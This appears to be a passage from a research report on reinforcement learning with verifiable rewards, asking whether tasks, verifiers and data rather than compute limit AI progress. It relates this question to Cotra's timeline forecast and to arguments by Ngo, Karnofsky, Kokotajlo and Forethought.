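Ordinary documents can also supply tasks. In one method that He, Zuo and colleagues describe, the model reasons before predicting the next piece of a document and is rewarded if the prediction is right. Another rewards reasoning according to how much it raises the probability of the text that actually follows. Others turn questions and answers from the web into multiple-choice tests in subjects such as law and physics.

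Nobody has to label this material, and it covers far more subjects than maths and programming. He, Zuo and colleagues argue that the supply is effectively unlimited, but Epoch AI estimates that the public web holds only about 100 trillion distinct tokens worth training on. These methods use more compute to learn more from each page, which could make the supply of human text last considerably longer, but they still depend on it. They also reward the model for agreeing with the text, including its mistakes.

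### Rewards from the model's own confidence

A model can even be trained without outside answers. Majority voting has the model attempt a question many times and rewards the attempts that give the most common answer. Other methods reward the model for assigning high probabilities to its own words.

Rewarding a model for matching its own most common answer can work surprisingly well at first. In one experiment, the most common answer was right for only 37% of questions, but 92% of the individual rewards were right. When the model's wrong answers are scattered, most of them differ from the most common answer, even if that answer is also wrong, so they correctly get no reward.

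The reward strengthens the most common answer whether it is right or wrong. He, Zuo and colleagues show that each full round of idealised training multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a constant. Suppose the constant is 2 and 40% of attempts initially give the same wrong answer, more than give any other. After four rounds, 91% of attempts give that answer. Real updates move in the same direction, but only part of the way in each round.

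He, Zuo and colleagues tested majority voting on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. At first the model did as well as it did when trained with the true answers, but then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. They tried five kinds of confidence reward and many settings, and nearly all the runs eventually got worse. Even the most stable settings lasted only about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the questions. Some rewards led to very short answers and others to repetitive ones.

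They also trained the model on 25 individual maths problems. For only 3 of them did training change whether the model's usual answer was right. For the other 22, it made the model more confident. The method can therefore bring out what a model already knows, which is useful on small sets of questions. But it can't reliably correct the model's mistakes, which is a serious limit for a developer hoping to replace human data.

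A modest amount of outside checking helps a lot. In another experiment in Gupta and Joshi's review, researchers kept majority voting but used Lean to check the winning answer. The average score across nine benchmarks was 35.4%, compared with 35.6% from training on the true answers.

### Have easily checked fields improved faster?

AI systems have improved very quickly at formal mathematics. Max Tan recounts that DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024 and a system from the company Harmonic reached gold-medal level in 2025. Another system now solves nearly 88% of the problems in PutnamBench, a set of university-level and competition problems.

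Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, requires exact answers to research-level problems. QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. Epoch AI corrected the problem set between those dates, but the corrections can't account for such a large difference.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers.

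We would expect this contrast if RLVR mainly improves work that a program can check, but it doesn't show that RLVR is the cause. Two papers are a very small sample, and relying on an author's judgement is a different test from checking against an exact answer. Fields also differ in how much training data they offer a model before reinforcement learning begins. Forethought points out that data about coding is plentiful, but little of it demonstrates good research taste.

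A verifier also helps after training, because a system can generate many attempts and keep one that passes. One theorem-proving system tried up to 25,600 proofs for its hardest problems. In the second half of his thesis, Tan raised a language model's pass rate on a small set of Lean tasks from 46.2% to 69.2% without reinforcement learning or any other change to the model. He gave it a program that broke the tasks into parts and used the error messages to repair them.

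Even when a model improves during RLVR, the verifier's verdicts may not be the cause. In one experiment, researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards, and its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama models gained little or got worse. Gupta and Joshi report that the cause is still in dispute. One possibility is that Qwen had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, it could complete the rest word for word 55% of the time, compared with 4% for a Llama model. The gains mostly vanished on AIME 2025, a newer test.

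### Does training in one field help in others?

The most direct way to find out how far RLVR's gains carry over to other fields is to train a model in one field and test it in another. In the experiments by Tan, Geng and colleagues described earlier, training on maths did little to improve performance in other subjects.

Training in Zeng and colleagues' more varied environments raised a small model's average score across maths, programming and logic benchmarks, but a program can check the answers to all of them. The result is only weak evidence of whether such training improves a legal argument or the choice of a research project.

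A verifier's errors in one field can also harm a model's performance in others. Gupta and Joshi report that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's score on a set of school science questions fell from 73.9% to 43.9% when Cai and colleagues trained it with uncorrected errors in its maths rewards.

All of these tests used models much smaller than the leading ones, and the leading models may transfer skills better. But Forethought judges that generalisation from reinforcement learning is still fairly limited. If that continues, it expects that automating AI research may require training data for most parts of the job, either from recordings of researchers at work or from many new environments.

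## Does this confirm the forecasts' assumption or change what limits progress?

Cotra forecast when transformative AI would arrive by estimating when the necessary computation would become affordable, and assumed that suitable data and environments would be available by then. RLVR partly supports that assumption, because a developer who has tasks and verifiers can keep generating attempts to train on for as long as the compute lasts. But it doesn't settle where the tasks and verifiers will come from, which people were already debating in 2020.

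### How the findings fit into Cotra's formula

Cotra's formula multiplies the compute for one subjective second (F), the effective horizon (H) and the number of samples (K·P^α). The RLVR studies did not test this formula, so the mapping below is this report's interpretation of their results.

| Finding | Term | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The model can make new attempts on demand | K·P^α | Supplies samples without changing how many the model needs |
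| Pre-training gives the model partial competence | K·P^α | Cuts the number of attempts needed |
| Most attempts fail, or the verifier makes mistakes | K | Raises the number of attempts needed |
| The verifier grades only the outcome | H | Rises towards the length of an attempt |
| A teacher model or an error message allows grading of each token | H | Falls |
| The environment needs its own processors | None | Adds compute that the formula leaves out |
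| People build tasks and verifiers | None | Adds money, expert labour and time |

Failed attempts and verifier errors affect K and not H, because a developer can make up for them by running more attempts in parallel.

Pre-training makes the biggest difference to how many attempts RLVR needs. For a model with 671 billion parameters, the size of R1-Zero's base model, Cotra's formula gives about 5 trillion samples at her central values. DeepSeek pre-trained the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which is fairly close if each token counts as one sample. RLVR then took only 5.3 million attempts, about a millionth of the formula's figure. If it had taken 5 trillion attempts, it would have used about 35,000 times as much compute as pre-training, instead of 3.75% as much.

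Cotra expected something like this. In her plan for automating customer service, a model first learns to predict ordinary text, then trains on transcripts of real calls, and finally goes through reinforcement learning on people's ratings. She thought the effective horizon would be much shorter than a phone call, because a large share of the training would go to learning to write sensible English, which has a horizon close to one token.

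By the same reasoning, R1-Zero's average horizon was almost exactly one token. Even if every attempt had run to 10,000 tokens, they would have added less than 0.4% to the pre-training tokens. If a developer spent as much compute on RLVR as on pre-training, the average horizon would still be below two tokens.

The average is this low only because R1-Zero needed so few attempts, probably in part because its pre-training text contained a lot of maths and code. The RLVR stage on its own has a much longer horizon. At three tokens per subjective second, an attempt of 10,000 tokens lasts nearly an hour and one of a million tokens lasts about four days, both within Cotra's medium band. To train skills that models learn poorly from text, developers will need many more of these long attempts.

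Inputs that the forecasts have no term for could also matter. For example, experts have to spend time building tasks, and a forecast that only compares the FLOP a model needs with the FLOP a developer can afford will miss a shortage of experts.

### The case that compute still sets the date

In July 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo published *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) One commenter disagreed, writing that "in the case of RL of course compute=data". The commenter pointed out that a lack of good simulators had not stopped anyone from mastering Go, and that OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on less than one full pass through its text. When models mastered one benchmark, researchers usually had others that the models hadn't mastered.

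Ngo replied that better environments might bring researchers much closer to AGI, so progress on existing ones wasn't the point. He asked whether people would know what to train on if they had 10,000 times as much compute and algorithms from ten years in the future.

Developers have since partly run that experiment. Training Grok 4 took about 1,700 times as much compute as training GPT-3. Developers found uses for the extra compute, first training on more text and then on exam questions and software tests. The commenter was right in that sense, but developers also had to make or buy many of the tasks. Zeng and colleagues' results suggest that more attempts at old problems can't replace new problems.

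The next argument is that companies can pay for the missing tasks. It comes from the comments on Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, which defends Cotra's report against criticism from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI. The commenter greghb objected that data might be a much bigger obstacle than compute. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, replied that companies can usually get more data by paying for it. A company that spends $10 billion on compute for one training run could spend another $1 billion employing 2,000 professionals for five years to build environments and collect data.

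Current prices allow a rough check of his figures. At $2 per chip-hour, $10 billion buys about 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP. If a developer spent all of it on million-token attempts and visited each task 25 times, it would use about 5.6 million tasks. The other $1 billion would buy 5 million tasks at $200 each but only 500,000 at $2,000. His budget is about right for cheap tasks and far too small for expensive ones, unless the developer reuses them for later models.

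Even expensive tasks wouldn't delay the forecast very long if developers could buy as many as they wanted at a steady price. If tasks cost as much as the compute, a fixed budget would buy half as much compute. Training compute has been growing about 3.6-fold a year, so developers would make up the difference in six or seven months. If tasks cost ten times as much as the compute, the delay would be just under two years. Longer delays would require tasks that developers couldn't buy, or could buy only slowly.

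Kokotajlo also argued that the data only has to be obtainable for one transformative task. Karnofsky doubted this, writing that if there were five or more independent tasks whose automation would transform the world, somebody would have to explain why such transformations have been so rare in history.

Karnofsky expected developers to concentrate on data once compute was plentiful. He suggested that they could record researchers and contractors at work, or design products that collect data as people use them. He thought science and engineering might be especially suitable, because much of that work leaves a digital record. He also suggested that AI systems could compete with one another, since most of the challenge in the human environment comes from other people.

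Developers turned to data and began paying for tasks while they were still short of chips. This suggests that compute and tasks can limit progress at the same time.

Scott Alexander's 2026 review of the forecast, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, also favours compute. It draws on John Crox's 2025 report card on Tom Davidson's later version of Cotra's model. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute, which combines the amount of compute with the efficiency of algorithms, to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year. It grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, as compute grew by a factor of 3.6 and algorithmic efficiency by 3.0. They had assumed that algorithms would improve by a factor of only about 1.3 a year. If these figures are right, algorithms account for about three quarters of the error. With the newer figures, Davidson's model gives a date of 2030.

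Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to reach a fixed score halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for a transformative model and warned that she had spent less time on this part than on any other.

A data shortage that Cotra had overlooked would have made her forecast too early, but the forecast turned out too late. Faster progress elsewhere has therefore outweighed any such shortage so far. Some of that progress may also have come from data, since Forethought considers it quite plausible that better data accounts for a large part of the measured gains in "algorithmic" efficiency. If so, algorithmic efficiency, the term Cotra got most wrong, includes work on filtering text, hiring experts and building environments.

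The forecast's shortest horizons could still be right. Alexander thinks recent models rule them out, because these models can already do most tasks that take people seconds and still aren't AGI. But the length of task a trained model can do is different from H, which measures how much experience goes into each training sample. Cotra's median for the short-horizon band was 10^31 FLOP, about 20,000 times Grok 4's total. Five years of algorithmic progress at a factor of 3 a year would still leave Grok 4 short by a factor of about 80.

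### The case that tasks now set the date

Ngo compared two hypotheses. Under the "easy paths" hypothesis, many different training environments would lead to general intelligence. Under the "hard paths" hypothesis, few would, and in most environments the model would get stuck with narrow skills. He thought people interested in AI timelines weren't taking the hard paths hypothesis seriously enough.

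He pointed out that researchers had expected chess, Go and StarCraft to require general intelligence, but each time they got a program that was good at one game. Training rewards a model for its score on the tasks it is given and does not directly reward being good at others.

Ngo argued that human evolution doesn't show that a suitable environment is likely to arise without a designer. Only generally intelligent beings can ask the question, so they will always find that their own environment was suitable, however rare such environments are. He imagined other species having as many neurons as people do, with no added weight or energy use, and then evolving for a hundred million years. He expected that most still wouldn't learn to do advanced mathematics. Some are too solitary to need language, and others can't handle tools. If general intelligence depends on many such conditions, designers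 might have trouble reproducing them.

So far, pre-training looks more like an easy path and RLVR more like a hard one. Pre-training taught models many subjects at once, while the measured gains from RLVR have mostly been on tasks similar to those used in training.

In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra said that many specialised models might together transform the world before any single model could. In that case, a developer would still need tasks for every speciality, but not an environment that produced general intelligence.

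greghb's objection was about the forecast's method. Cotra had mentioned an adjustment for missing data and environments without estimating its size, and he thought the subject deserved as much analysis as compute. Language models had been lucky, he argued, because people had already written huge amounts of text for them to predict. If that approach stopped working, researchers wouldn't know what other data they needed, and a forecaster couldn't estimate how long it would take to get. He also disclosed that he had worked on language benchmarks, which might make him think the problem harder than it is.

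Kokotajlo argued that money can buy data. greghb replied that most familiar examples involve data that was easy to make, such as translated sentences, and that data for a transformative task may be hard to make because the task itself is hard. Kokotajlo also noted that people learn from very little data. greghb answered that evolution has already shaped a child's brain, whereas Cotra's forecast is about neural networks, which can do much less with a lifetime of experience. Karnofsky agreed with greghb on this point and expected that developers would have to train a network extensively before it could learn as efficiently as a person.

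RLVR has weakened part of greghb's case, because it gave developers something useful to do with compute besides predicting more text. But he also warned that researchers couldn't train a model for general language ability because they had no good way to measure it. The same problem limits RLVR wherever developers lack a reliable verifier.

Karnofsky conceded that data and environments were a plausible "major blocker" and that Cotra's report would be "a lot stronger" if it said more about them. He called this one of the most compelling objections to the report and found it stronger than the points Yudkowsky emphasised. He still thought Cotra's dates were reasonable, partly because several decades is a very long time to work on such a problem.

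That defence is weaker now that faster algorithmic progress has moved the model's date to around 2030. Developers would have only a few years to find the data that Karnofsky expected them to find over decades. In a passage Karnofsky quotes in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Cotra says her model probably overestimates the chance of transformative AI in the very short term, such as by 2025. A few years isn't long to build up datasets and other infrastructure, even if the computation is affordable.

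Bing Liu, head of research at Scale AI, which sells training data, writes that the bottleneck is now building rich and realistic environments, not data. His company benefits if developers agree. The evidence on text data also contradicts his claim that data is no longer the bottleneck, since a better base model raises the level that reinforcement learning can reach.

### Forethought's answer

Forethought treats data separately, as greghb wanted, and distinguishes three kinds of shortage. A developer lacks quantity if it needs more of the same kind of data, such as extra coding tasks at the same difficulty. It lacks quality if it needs better or harder examples of the same skills. It lacks coverage if its data leaves out a skill altogether, for instance if it has thousands of finished spreadsheets but no record of how anyone built them.

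Task generators can supply more training tasks, and better ones if they raise the difficulty as the model improves, but they cover only the subjects their designers chose.

Forethought considers these shortages in three phases. In the first, AI systems improve until they match people at AI research. In the second, a "software intelligence explosion", AI systems do the research and rapidly improve AI software while the supply of chips grows slowly. In the third, AI learns to do most other jobs.

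The title of the essay *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* refers to the second phase. Forethought says that data might cause a significant delay in the first phase, depending on how well reinforcement learning generalises and how hard it is to collect data on AI research. This more cautious judgement is the relevant one for Cotra's forecast, which is about reaching a transformative model.

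Forethought doesn't expect the quantity of data to be a bottleneck once the second phase begins. Forecasts of rapid software progress extrapolate improvements that achieve the same ability with less compute and data, and researchers can reuse the same data across experiments. Some improvements work better at larger scale, and Forethought thinks this could well stop progress from accelerating, but it counts that as a shortage of compute.

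Data quality is more of a concern. Forethought suggests that data has a rough "human-quality ceiling", the best material developers can get from experts and things people have built. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples, which brings its data closer to that ceiling. To go beyond it, AI systems would have to spend a long time reasoning to produce better examples than any expert could, or design environments that reward better software than any that exists. Forethought thinks this is possible but harder than collecting what experts already know.

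The coverage problem arises because little has been written about new discoveries. Today's models learned about the Transformer, the network design behind most language models, from millions of articles, tutorials and programs that use it. If an AI system invents a replacement, the next model will have only a few write-ups to learn from. Models need far more examples than people do, so they may be worse at using the new design than the old one. Forethought calls this the "paradigm tax". Developers could reduce it by having models write many varied examples or by finding ways to learn from less data.

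Forethought argues that both problems slow progress without stopping it from accelerating. Suppose successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If data problems make each take 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and each still takes half as long as the one before. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the second phase take more than twice as long.

This depends on the handicap staying roughly constant. If it doubled with every improvement, each of the three improvements would take 12 months, and progress wouldn't accelerate. A constant handicap is a reasonable assumption for work that a proof checker or compiler can judge, because checking doesn't become less accurate as the model improves. For other work, the handicap could well grow, since the hardest human-built tasks already need extra checking by experts. Forethought expects that the handicap won't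 grow, but this is a judgement that no experiment has tested at the level of ability in question.

Forethought expects that AI systems in the third phase will have found ways to learn from about as little data as people do. Its main argument is that learning methods carry over between fields much better than trained models do, as AlphaZero's method did between chess and Go. A thousand people recording their work for four months would supply such methods with about 300 years of experience in a job. Companies may refuse to share their data, but Forethought expects competition and exclusive contracts to overcome most of their reluctance. It guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year.

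But AlphaZero needed 44 million games to learn chess, so it doesn't show that a method can learn from little data. Forethought's forecast for the third phase therefore depends on a kind of learning that nobody has yet demonstrated.

### Observations that would separate the views

Developers could first test whether compute or tasks are the main limit by training one model on a fixed set of tasks for much longer. The pass rate should keep rising if compute is the main limit, but level off until the developer adds new tasks if tasks are. Khatri and colleagues' largest run did level off, but they stopped it at 100,000 GPU-hours. A run with ten times as many GPU-hours would cost about $2 million at $2 an hour, which a leading developer could easily afford.

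A flat result wouldn't rule out further progress from compute, because larger models have higher ceilings. Developers would also need to test several model sizes, preferably pre-trained on the same text. If the ceiling keeps rising with model size while the text and tasks stay the same, developers can still make progress by using more compute, though they would have to use it for pre-training as well as for attempts.

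Machine-made tasks need a similar test, with a wider range of subjects and many more environments than He and colleagues' 400. A developer could have models choose the subjects and write 4,000 environments, then 40,000. It could then train a model on each set and test it on work that people selected independently. If performance improves with each increase, compute can supply variety as well as quantity. If the gains stop while new human-built tasks continue to help, people are still supplying something the models can't.

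Developers spend far less on environments than on compute, which could mean either that tasks are plentiful or that developers can't find enough good ones to buy. Prices would help to distinguish these explanations. Tasks are scarce if developers pay more each year for tasks of the same quality and still can't get enough, while supply is keeping up if prices fall as developers buy more.

According to a 2025 post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, some people argue that developers have so far scaled up reinforcement learning with poor environments, and that good ones will bring a big jump in ability. The post's author doubts that they will. If ability did jump soon after developers acquired much better environments, without a matching increase in compute, that would be strong evidence that poor environments had been holding models back. Steady progress would be harder to interpret,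 because developers are constantly improving their environments and adding compute.

The answer depends most on whether the gains from RLVR extend to work that is hard to check. To test this directly, researchers could train some copies of one base model with RLVR and others without it, then give all of them open-ended research problems. Experts would judge the results without knowing which copy had produced them. If copies trained only on maths and code also chose better experiments, developers could make substantial progress with the tasks they already know how to make. Otherwise, they would have to build tasks for research judgement and verifiers that can assess it.
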